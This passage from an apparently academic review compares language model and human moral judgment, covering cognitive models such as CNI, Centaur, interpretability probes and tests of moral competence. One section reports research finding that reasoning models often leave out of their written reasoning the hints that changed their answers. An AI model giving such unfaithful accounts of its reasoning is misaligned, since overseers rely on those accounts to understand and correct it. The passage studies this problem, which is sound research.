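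Emotional content still had some effect of its own. When Qwen3-4B judged whether everyday actions were wrong, unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" by over 15 percentage points compared with neutral ones. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. Reasoning reduced the effect in the easy cases but did not remove it.

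Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests why. After a story about a messy roommate, the model wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and discussed how that might influence the decision, treating the story as evidence about what the user was likely to do. Reasoning can therefore lead the same model either to discount an irrelevant story or to treat it as relevant.

### Two processes or a longer prompt?

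None of these results requires two competing processes. An unpleasant story, a description of the trolley and a chain of thought all work by adding text that the model uses to compute its answer. Changes in wording can also affect a model's answers far more than reasoning does. Describing the switch case raised GPT-4o's approval from 14% to 100%, whereas turning on reasoning changed no more than 9% of any model's verdicts in Madur's experiment. This comparison is rough because the scenarios and models were different.

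The footbridge difference between OpenAI's ordinary and reasoning models is the strongest candidate for an exception. Researchers could test it in a single model by interrupting its chain of thought at several points and asking for a verdict each time. If Greene is right, the model should reject the push when interrupted early and increasingly accept it when interrupted later, while its verdicts on the switch stay the same. The test would need unfamiliar stories with the same structure, because a model that recognizes the footbridge case may just be recalling the standard arguments in the order philosophers usually give them.

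## Fitting models of human moral judgment to language model answers

The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would have broken a deontological principle. The article counts recent Claude models as the most deontological in the test. But a model might refuse such a request because of the principle, because the consequences would be bad, or because it refuses many requests in general. The same ambiguity affects experiments on deliberation. If reasoning makes a model approve of more sacrifices, the model may be giving more weight to the number of lives or less to the norm against killing.

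Psychologists separate these possibilities by fitting a cognitive model, a formula that predicts answers from features of the scenario. The formula has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. The values that best reproduce someone's answers are estimates of how much each component contributed to those answers.

### The CNI model

In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model, which Ng and colleagues used to study the effect of thinking about reasons. Its parameters are C for consequences, N for norms and I for inaction. Estimating them takes four versions of each dilemma. In *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), Gawronski and Ng give the example of a hospital director in a developing country whose patient, a foreign student with an immune deficiency, has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a medicine that will stop the virus from spreading but kill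 her. In the other two, the director can save her life by taking her out of quarantine and sending her home, which may spread the virus. A norm forbids the first act and requires the second.

The virus is either deadly to children and the elderly or causes only stomach cramps. If it is deadly, the benefits of giving the medicine outweigh the harms, but the harms of breaking the quarantine outweigh the benefits. If it causes only cramps, the reverse is true in both cases. A language model that simply avoided acting whenever the word "deadly" appeared would therefore not get a high C.

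The CNI model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the consequences decide. If they don't, the norm decides with probability N. If neither decides, the respondent chooses inaction with probability I. An I above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction, and one below 0.5 a preference for action. The last column shows the results for an invented respondent with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6:

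| The norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of inaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Larger than the costs | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)I$ | 0.532 |
| Forbids the act | Smaller than the costs | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)I$ | 0.832 |
| Requires the act | Larger than the costs | $(1-C)(1-N)I$ | 0.252 |
| Requires the act | Smaller than the costs | $C + (1-C)(1-N)I$ | 0.552 |

In the first row, the consequences do not determine the response in 70% of cases. The norm then leads to inaction in 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of all cases. In the remaining 0.42, the respondent chooses inaction 60% of the time, which adds 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.252, for a total of 0.532.

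A researcher can calculate C, N and I from the four rates alone. The difference between the first two rows is C, or 0.832 − 0.532 = 0.3. The difference between the first and third rows is $(1-C)N$, or 0.28, and dividing it by $1-C$, or 0.7, gives N = 0.4. Dividing the third rate, 0.252, by $(1-C)(1-N)$, or 0.42, gives I = 0.6.

The footbridge case and most other sacrificial dilemmas belong in the first row, where the norm forbids a beneficial act. The inaction rate of 0.532 would be the same for someone who ignored both norms and consequences and chose inaction 53.2% of the time, or for someone with C = 0.468 and N = 1, who always followed either consequences or the norm.

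In human research, the separation can change the interpretation of a result. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* compared people with Internet addiction and a control group. The addicted group had a much lower N (0.197 versus 0.364), but the groups did not differ significantly in C. People with Internet addiction can therefore look more utilitarian in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas without being more concerned about the greater good.

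Data can also contradict the CNI model, because it has only three parameters to fit four rates. The model implies that making the costs outweigh the benefits raises inaction by the same amount whether the norm forbids the act or requires it. If the increase were 30 percentage points in one case and 5 in the other, no values of C, N and I would reproduce the rates exactly. Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fit human data adequately, with a few exceptions. In a study that tested people twice, a month apart, the two estimates correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N but only 0.41 for I.

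### Process dissociation

An older method, process dissociation, uses only dilemmas in which a norm forbids the act. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the example of torturing someone to stop a bomb. If it is a pipe bomb, the norm and the consequences point in different directions, and if it is a paint bomb, both count against torture. The method estimates a utilitarian inclination, U, and a deontological one, D:

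$$U = p(\text{reject} \mid \text{paint}) - p(\text{reject} \mid \text{pipe}), \qquad D = \frac{p(\text{reject} \mid \text{pipe})}{1-U}.$$

The invented respondent's first two rates give U = 0.3, the same as C, and D = 0.532 / 0.7 = 0.76. D combines the effect of norms with the preference for inaction, so someone who rarely acts will appear strongly deontological.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used process dissociation to measure how language models influence people. They instructed GPT-4o to argue from either deontological or utilitarian principles, and 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions. The deontological version raised only people's D, and the utilitarian version raised only their U. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U immediately afterwards, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks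 later.

An ordinary approval rate would have shown only that the groups had diverged. However, the higher D could partly reflect more reluctance to act. The participants also answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some of the lasting effect may come from remembering particular conclusions.

### CNI estimates for language models

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, fitted the CNI model to answers from three open models, all since superseded. They used 12 stories in four versions each and ran every version ten times at temperature zero. These are their estimates for the condition in which nobody else would observe the decision, beside human ones:

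| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, groups in six experiments from 2017 | 0.16–0.25 | 0.15–0.40 | 0.44–0.61 |
| People, *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-R1's answers show why the separation is useful. It accepted 67% of the forbidden acts that did more good than harm, compared with 9% for Llama and none for Qwen, so it would look highly utilitarian in an ordinary sacrificial dilemma. But it also accepted 58% of the forbidden acts that did more harm than good. Its C is zero, and its low I indicates that it accepted most acts of any kind.

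DeepSeek's low I and Qwen's I of 1.00 may partly reflect yes–no bias. The CNI design reverses what the norm recommends, but the models always indicated acceptance by answering "yes".

The estimates are also much less precise than their published margins of error suggest. Of the 24 acceptance rates that Wu and Deng give for models deciding alone, 23 are whole numbers of twelfths. This is what one would expect if a model gave the same answer all ten times to nearly every version of a story. There are then about 48 independent answers per model and condition, not 480, and the margins should be roughly three times as wide. DeepSeek's N would no longer be distinguishable from zero. (The published intervals for Qwen's N and I also appear to be swapped, since the one for N runs from 0.87 to 1.13.)

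Whether the CNI model fits also depends on the sample size. When the costs outweighed the benefits, DeepSeek's rate of inaction rose by 8 points for forbidden acts but fell by 17 points for required ones. Under the CNI equations, the two changes should be equal. If all 480 answers were independent, a standard test would reject the CNI model for all three language models. With 48 answers, the discrepancies could easily be chance, because 17 points is only two stories out of 12. So either the CNI model fits badly or the estimates are too rough to support much beyond the large differences in I.

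Wu and Deng also report that Qwen's sensitivity to norms (N) fell from 0.50 to 0.33 when the prompt said that others would observe its decision. It accepted 8 of the 24 required acts instead of 12.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave CNI dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rated the acts either alone or after a discussion among two or three copies of itself. An earlier study had found that groups of people make more utilitarian judgments than individuals do, solely because groups are more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues concluded that the models' pooled results fit that pattern, because discussion significantly raised approval only of acts that were both required and beneficial.

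They inferred this from average ratings instead of estimating the parameters, and the equations point to a different result. Raising the invented respondent's C from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers inaction by 3.6 points for beneficial acts that a norm requires, but by 7.6 points for those that a norm forbids. A higher C should therefore have been easier to see in the forbidden acts, where the pooled ratings showed no significant change. The individual models also differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when that was beneficial. Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to some choices with worse outcomes, which does not look like greater sensitivity to consequences.

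### The dispute over the parameters

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin object that the CNI model depends on what they call perverse answers, such as approving an act that both breaks a norm and does more harm than good. People may give these answers because the stories are ambiguous about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. A group with a low N might therefore understand the stories differently instead of caring less about norms.

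Gawronski and colleagues reply that N only measures how much answers change when the norm changes, whatever the reason. That justifies how N is calculated, but its name, "sensitivity to moral norms", suggests that it measures what a respondent cares about. The ambiguity is more serious for a small language model, which may have misread the story. Before fitting parameters to the model's verdicts, researchers could check its understanding by asking which act the norm forbids and which outcome would be worse.

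### Theories that compute a verdict

The CNI model takes the norms and consequences in a story as given. Other cognitive models compute the verdict from a description of the situation.

In a 2015 theory by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, an observer represents a dilemma as a diagram of causes and effects, infers what the agent intended, and judges the act by its consequences and by whether the agent intended the harm. To infer whether the agent intended an outcome, the observer considers whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In the switch case, the agent would have no reason to divert the trolley if the five were going to survive anyway, so the agent intended to save them. But the agent would still divert it if the man on the side track were going to die anyway, so the agent did not intend his death. In the loop case, hitting the man stops the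 trolley. If the trolley were going to hit him anyway, the agent would not need to do anything, so the agent intended the collision.

If people and language models judge this way, they should find acts less permissible when they think the harm was intended. In the experiment by Fränken and colleagues, ratings of intention and permissibility were negatively correlated in people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, but more weakly in the two models. The models' verdicts may have depended less on intention. But their intention ratings also varied too little to correlate strongly with anything, which could explain the weaker correlations.

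Levine and colleagues have modeled moral judgments that don't depend on an existing rule or the act's actual consequences. One of their theories is that people universalize, which means asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do something felt free to do it. Suppose a lake's fish can survive three people using a powerful new hook, and only one person uses it. The fish would survive if two others wanted to use the hook and did, but would die out if twenty others did. People judge the one user more harshly when twenty others want to use the hook than when two do, even though the fish are equally safe in both cases.

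Under their other theory, which is contractualist, an exception to a rule is permissible if the people affected would agree to it in a negotiation. For example, most people in a line would let someone go ahead to ask for a napkin, because the wait is only a few seconds, but not to order lunch for ten people.

Jin and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, turned stories of this kind into a test set for language models. The stories involve breaking rules against cutting in line, interfering with other people's property, and cannonballing into a pool. The researchers led a model through the theory in steps, asking about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose from breaking it before asking for a verdict. The model's verdicts then matched people's more closely. This shows that the theory helps predict people's judgments. It is weak evidence that models follow the theory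 on their own, because the extra questions should have made little difference if models already did so reliably.

A much simpler theory is that people judge a person by adding up that person's good and bad acts. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a score rises with each comparison won, to test this on ten models. In a small human study, 25 participants said which of two people was morally better. Some comparisons set one very good act and one mildly bad act against two mildly good acts. On these, participants' agreement with the models' choice did not differ reliably from 50%. People and models may combine acts differently, but there were only five such comparisons.

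### Using a language model only to read the story

Human raters normally supply the numbers a cognitive model needs, such as how long the others in a line would have to wait. In 2023, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine proposed using a language model instead. The language model extracts the morally relevant features from each story, and a separate cognitive model combines them into a verdict. Their method predicted people's judgments of Jin and colleagues' stories better than earlier methods had.

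For cutting in line, the features might be the delay to others, $d$, and the benefit to the person who cuts, $b$, each rated from 0 to 10. A simple formula for the probability that people approve would be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_b b - w_d d)}},$$

where researchers estimate the weights $w$ from human judgments. If the prediction for a story is wrong, they can check whether the language model misjudged the delay or the formula gave delays too little weight. A verdict that comes directly from a language model can't be taken apart in this way.

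This design tests a theory of human judgment, so its success is not evidence that the language model judges as people do. The model might also do more than extract features from the text. If the prompt asks how much harm an act causes, the answer may already include an overall moral verdict, which the formula's output would then simply reflect. Factual questions, such as how many minutes the others would wait, reduce this risk. Researchers can also compare the model's answers with human ratings of the same features.

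Delphi is a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, its developers similarly recommend combining language models with systems that represent moral theories in a form that people and machines can both read.

### Centaur

Centaur replaces the formula with a language model that has 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues (2025) converted the 160 experiments in its training data into text, including the instructions, what participants saw and what they chose. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts. Training left the original parameters fixed and adjusted a much smaller set of added ones. It used only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so the model did not learn to write the experimenters' instructions.

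Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of participants it had not been trained on, and it usually outperformed cognitive models that psychologists had designed for the particular task. Each transcript contains a participant's earlier choices, which help to predict later ones. This helps considerably in a gambling task with a hundred rounds, but not in a between-subjects moral experiment, where each person reads one story and answers once.

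Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur is unlikely to contribute to a theory of human cognition, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* summarizes their reasons. They say that its developers did not test it severely enough. Later tests on moral scenarios partly support them, since Centaur was no closer to people than Llama was on reworded items. However, Centaur lacked the omission bias of Llama's chat version. Bowers and colleagues also point out that nothing limits Centaur to what a human mind can do. For example, a person forgets the start of a long list, while a language model can still use all of it. A theory of memory should explain this forgetting, but a model without the limit can at best imitate it.

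Their most basic objection is that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from a language model. If Centaur predicted that people would blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one, psychologists would still not know whether people did so because they saw the unlucky driver as more negligent or because of the harm itself. The three parameters of the CNI model are crude, but researchers can say what a change in each one means.

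Binz and colleagues respond by using Centaur's predictions to guide the search for explanations. If Centaur predicts certain choices well and an interpretable model doesn't, those choices contain a regularity that the interpretable model misses. Researchers can examine those choices, add the missing component to the interpretable model and compare the two models again. This is a sensible use of a good predictor, and it doesn't require Centaur to work like a mind.

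Van Rooij and colleagues prove that it is computationally infeasible to use observations alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Any model found this way must therefore fail on some inputs. The proof does not identify those inputs or show how common they are, so it leaves open whether Centaur or a successor could be accurate on ordinary moral vignettes.

### Different processes behind the same fit

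Centaur is hard to interpret because it has so many parameters, but even a simple model that fits perfectly may not describe the process behind the answers. This is the problem of identifiability. In the CNI equations, a single consideration decides each answer, but the invented respondent's rates are equally compatible with a process that weighs every consideration each time. In that process, the probability of inaction starts at 0.252, rises by 0.30 if the costs outweigh the benefits, and rises by 0.28 if the norm forbids the act. The results are 0.252, 0.552, 0.532 and 0.832, the same as before.

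The same rates could come from a respondent who always gives the same answer to the same story. A C of 0.3 might mean that consequences have a 30% chance of determining each answer, or that they always determine the answer in 30% of the stories and never in the rest. The second interpretation may fit language models better. In a story about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, Sauter and Schirmer found that some models completely reversed their choice once the prompt spelled out the consequences, whereas people shifted only moderately.

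The parameter values also depend on an assumption about whether consequences or norms come first in the equations. The same four rates give N = 0.40 and C = 0.30 if consequences come first, but N = 0.28 and C = 0.42 if norms do. With norms first, the respondent seems more sensitive to consequences than to norms, and no pattern of answers can show which order is right. Comparing a language model's N and C is therefore not enough to show that it is more sensitive to norms than to consequences. Comparing N between respondents is safer if both estimates use the same order, though Baron and Goodwin argue that the order could matter there as well.

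Tests of consistency also cannot show how a model reaches its answers. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a condition from economics for checking whether a stable set of preferences could have produced a set of choices. At least one model from every provider came close enough to pass. The paper concludes that these models behave as if nearly stable moral principles guided them. The "as if" is needed because a model could pass by weighing principles, by imitating a consistent author or by following a simple rule that happens to produce no contradictions.

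New experiments can narrow the possibilities by varying the number of people saved. If consequences either decide an answer or play no part in it, saving fifty people should have the same effect as saving five, because the benefits outweigh the harms in both cases. If the respondent weighs everything together, the effect should grow with the number. But a growing effect would not prove that the respondent weighs everything together, because consequences might also be more likely to decide the answer when more lives are at stake.

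## Whether matching verdicts come from matching reasoning

Different processes can produce the same answers, so it helps to specify in what sense people and language models match. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes which output the system gives for each input, the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

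*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses sorting as an example of how different procedures can produce the same output. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighboring items that are in the wrong order, while merge sort sorts two halves of a list and then combines them. Both return the same list, so the output can't show which procedure a computer used, but the running time can. For 1,000 items, bubble sort may need about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort about 10,000.

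Moral verdicts leave even more possibilities open, because researchers test only some of the possible stories. Suppose they ask about the woman with the white powder in only two cases, one where she poisons her friend on purpose and one where she knowingly adds sugar. A respondent who judges by her beliefs and one who judges by the result will give the same verdicts. A story where she adds sugar believing it is poison would separate them, but other rules would still fit the verdicts. If there were only 20 possible stories and researchers had tested 15, there would be $2^5 = 32$ ways to answer "yes" or "no" to the other five. Agreement on all 20 would establish that two respondents compute the same function, but one of them might be looking up stored answers.

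Researchers who want language models to stand in for human participants need the models to match people at the computational level, and only for the questions they plan to ask. The stronger hypothesis that Almeida and colleagues consider, that models share people's abstract logic, comes partway to claiming a match at the algorithmic level. Nobody claims a match at the level of implementation. A cognitive model such as the CNI model can be useful without describing the steps that lead to a judgment. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic explanation can help at the computational level even if a neural network's algorithm works quite differently.

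### The argument that human behavior is infeasible to learn

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues reject even the computational match as a general goal. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), they argue that no feasible procedure could learn humanlike behavior from examples. Their theorem concerns a learner that receives pairs of situations and human behaviors and must find a reasonably short program $A$ that satisfies

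$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon.$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B_s$ is the set of behaviors a person might show in it, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If 2 of 100 possible behaviors are humanlike, a random choice succeeds 2% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than that.

The proof uses another problem, which complexity theorists regard as intractable. A source produces pairs of data, and the task is to determine whether a short program can predict the second item from the first every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than chance. An efficient learner that worked on every source would solve this problem efficiently, because one could train it on some pairs and check whether its program beat chance on new ones. So if the problem is intractable, no such learner can exist.

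Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof requires a learner to work on every source, when it only needs to work on human behavior, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess. The same proof would show that a computer can't learn the easy task of telling dark pictures from light ones.

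This objection seems right, and if it is, the theorem doesn't establish that a model trained on human data must fail on some inputs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning humanlike behavior is feasible. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a model uses some of the same steps as people when it judges ordinary moral stories.

Van Rooij and Guest also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they call current AI systems "decoys" because researchers may mistake success on particular tasks for humanlike cognition. Researchers can address this worry by collecting other data along with the verdicts.

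### What people and models think of a whistleblower

Wu and Dreher asked about motives as well as moral character in their experiment on the physician who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing. In four between-subjects conditions, the physician stays silent, reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, reports it to an outside regulator, or tells a national newspaper. The human ratings came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people. The five models, from 2024 and 2025, each gave 200 responses per condition for each sample.

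The models' average character ratings correlated with those of the first human sample at 0.90 to 0.95, and with those of the second at 0.75 to 0.94. But each correlation is based on only four averages, one per condition. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the physician who stayed silent and the one who went to the newspaper almost the same (4.09 and 4.08 out of 6).

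The ratings of motives differed more clearly. The table shows how much average ratings changed when the physician disclosed the fraud in any way instead of staying silent, using the version of the story given to the first sample:

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +0.62 |
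| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +0.62 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | +0.26 |

People rated the whistleblower as more dutiful and less selfish, but also more hostile and no more eager to help. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to people's ratings of character, yet it rated the whistleblower as much more eager to help and slightly less hostile. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B all rated every good motive higher and every bad one lower. This could happen if the models approved of the disclosure and rated the whistleblower favorably on everything else. But the changes in hostility were small, so this is only a possible explanation.

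Wu and Dreher also measured how strongly each perceived motive was associated with judgments of character. People who saw more hostility in the physician judged the physician's character less favorably. This association was significantly weaker in every model than in people, except in Gemini, where the difference was just short of significant (P = 0.051). But many of the models' ratings were at or near the top of the scale, which can weaken an association. When Wu and Dreher repeated the analysis with fewer model responses, to match the size of the human samples, GPT-4o's difference remained significant in only 59% of the repetitions.

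Wu and Dreher acknowledge that their results do not show the order in which a model forms its judgments. The models rated motives and character in a single response, so either rating could have influenced the other. The study does show that the models no longer match people at the computational level once the questions go beyond character. A psychologist who used these models to find out why people admire or distrust whistleblowers would get the wrong answer.

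### Breaking the purpose of a rule

Almeida and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-4 when they reran a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues on what counts as breaking a rule. The original participants were 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland. The stories varied in whether someone violated a rule's text, whether they violated its purpose, and whether that purpose was morally good or bad.

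A town might ban dogs from a park either to protect nesting birds or to keep out a minority whose members own most of the dogs. Either purpose can be violated without breaking the text of the rule. Someone might let a cat loose among the nests, or a member of the minority might walk in without a dog. In Flanagan and colleagues' stories, violating a good purpose raised people's ratings of whether the rule had been broken by 2.02 points, while violating a bad purpose raised them by only 0.35 points, which was not significant.

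The participants had also rated whether the person in the story did a bad thing. When Flanagan and colleagues added this rating to their analysis, it accounted for the effect of how morally good or bad the purpose was. They took this as a sign that people judge a rule to have been broken partly because they disapprove of the conduct.

All four models from 2023 also gave more weight to good purposes than to bad ones. GPT-4's average ratings correlated most strongly with people's, at 0.92, compared with 0.59 to 0.65 for the other models. But disapproval didn't account for the effect in GPT-4 or Claude 2.1, where the moral quality of the purpose still changed how much violating it mattered. Only Gemini Pro had exactly the same pattern of significant results as people, although its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.62.

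Reduced variation can't explain GPT-4's mismatch, because the models' answers varied almost as much as people's in this study. The statistical method is a bigger concern, since an effect of the same size can be significant in one data set and not in another, and Gemini's data set is missing 33 of its 400 ratings. The rating of whether someone did a bad thing may also be a crude measure of disapproval. If so, the analysis would leave some of the purpose's effect unexplained even if disapproval caused all of it.

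The rerun on causation tests a proposed reasoning process more directly. When people judge whether a rule-breaker caused an outcome, they may imagine what would have happened if nobody had broken the rule. If the outcome needed two people's actions, it would not have happened in the imagined case, so the rule-breaker seems more of a cause. If one person's action was enough, it would have happened anyway, so the rule-breaker seems less of a cause.

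All four models treated the rule-breaker as more of a cause when both actions were needed, although this effect was uncertain in Claude 2.1. When one action was enough, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still did so (effect sizes of 1.20 and 0.71), while people do the opposite. The proposed explanation of people's answers therefore doesn't fit those of these two models. The effects in Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 were in the same direction as in people, but could be due to chance (−0.48 and −0.33).

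### Written reasons, in models and in people

A model's chain of thought may leave out what influenced its verdict, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it only 1–20% of the time. It also cites a 2026 study by Young, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models and depended more on a model's training than on its size. In other work it describes, training that rewarded only correct answers made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without making answers less accurate.

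Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models that cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. Madur's comparison of verdicts with reasoning on and off is a rough version of this test. At most 9% of any model's verdicts changed, so the models could evidently reach most of them without the extra reasoning.

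Many faithfulness tests use questions with known answers, so their results may not carry over to moral dilemmas. The paired frames used in omission bias research would make a good test for moral reasoning. If a model recommends surgery only when the surgery is already scheduled, but explains both answers in terms of risks and benefits, its explanations omit the scheduling that changed its answer.

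People might fail this test too. Almeida and colleagues point out that people are overconfident about how well they can explain things and have little access to some of their own mental processes. They cite research on explanatory knowledge and perception, not moral judgment, but moral judgments may have the same problem. In Kneer and Machery's experiment, for instance, participants who had already blamed the mother may have raised their estimates of the danger to justify their verdict.

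If people often make up their reasons after reaching a verdict, a model that gives similar reasons may be imitating their justifications, not the process behind their verdicts. Unfaithful reasons would also not be enough to distinguish a model from people. A fair comparison would give people and models the same manipulated stories and check how often each mentions the detail that changed the verdict. The story of the unlucky mother would work well for this. If people blame her more when they read that her son drowned but cite only her carelessness, they have left out the influence of the outcome.

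Psychologists still disagree about whether the Knobe effect is a bias and whether utilitarian judgments depend on slow reasoning. Until they settle such questions, nobody can say exactly which algorithm a model would have to share with people to reason as they do.

### Moral categories inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity in far more detail than a person's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined the activations of 14 base and fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of vignettes about one moral foundation, such as loyalty. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average for contrasting vignettes. The result is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the model's activation space.

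The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation, without the labels, and measured how far each post's activations lay along each direction. The directions separated the posts in line with people's labels. The base models already had this structure, and fine-tuning changed parts of it.

To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of one to the model's activations as it ran:

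$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. This shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways. Sauter and Schirmer used a similar technique to make models more or less sensitive to the context of a dilemma.

A direction found in short vignettes also picked out the right Reddit posts, which suggests that models don't only match surface wording. These results are weaker evidence about how a model reaches its verdicts without intervention. Adding a direction can change a model's answer, just as layer patching can change how it judges side effects, but the model may normally reach its verdict in some other way. Removing the direction would be a more informative test, because a model that still condemned disloyalty without its loyalty direction could not have been relying on it.

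The distinction between encoding and use matters even more when researchers only read the activations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each of six foundations in three small base models. The probes found distinct but related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A model could well encode these categories because they help it predict text, whether or not it uses them to make judgments.

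The probes showed no sign of the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals and those that hold groups together. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, one from each group. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so no result could have been statistically significant. Each probe also had just 64 training sentences.

Even a clear result would be hard to assign to one of Marr's levels of analysis. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that algorithm and implementation are not clearly separate in neural networks. A direction for loyalty in a model's activations might be a step in the model's reasoning or a detail of how the network stores information about a text.

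### Testing for moral competence

Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a way to test whether a model understands moral problems in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the central difficulty they identify, the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect.

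They propose looking for evidence that would refute competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, describes the main parts of the plan. Researchers would write unfamiliar cases designed to keep a model from succeeding by guessing the expected answer. They would run each case in several wordings and formats, and change both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference, so a competent model's verdict should depend on the party and not on the day.

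Moral norms also vary between cultures, a problem that better-designed questions can't solve, so the group suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but accepts that future ones might be.

These tests would still measure answers, so passing them could not identify the algorithm, but they could rule out many poor imitations. The reworded scenarios that GPT-4o mini failed are an example, since a model that overlooks the difference between wrongfully and rightfully convicted prisoners isn't responding to the relevant consideration. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also assesses more than the verdict, testing whether a model can find the relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgment and recognize when it needs more information.

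Others think the skeptics have underestimated the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) conclude that the task used in the benchmark MoReBench failed to bring out much of what the models could do. MoReBench scores models' analyses of dilemmas against lists of criteria written by philosophers. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the analyses by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68–72%. When the models were asked to write lists of criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done, their lists covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

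Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, listed 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%, though Llama's analyses scored only 53.5%. Even weak models therefore seem able to list considerations, and this ability is little evidence about whether those considerations determine a model's verdict. Zhu and Lazar also treat listing considerations and organizing them into a sound answer as different abilities.

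A model can be competent in Haas and colleagues' sense without reasoning as people do. If the outcome effect is a mistake, a model that doesn't show it would be less like people but more competent. A psychologist using a model in place of human participants would need it to make the same mistake people do, and to make it for the same reason if the study aims to explain the mistake.
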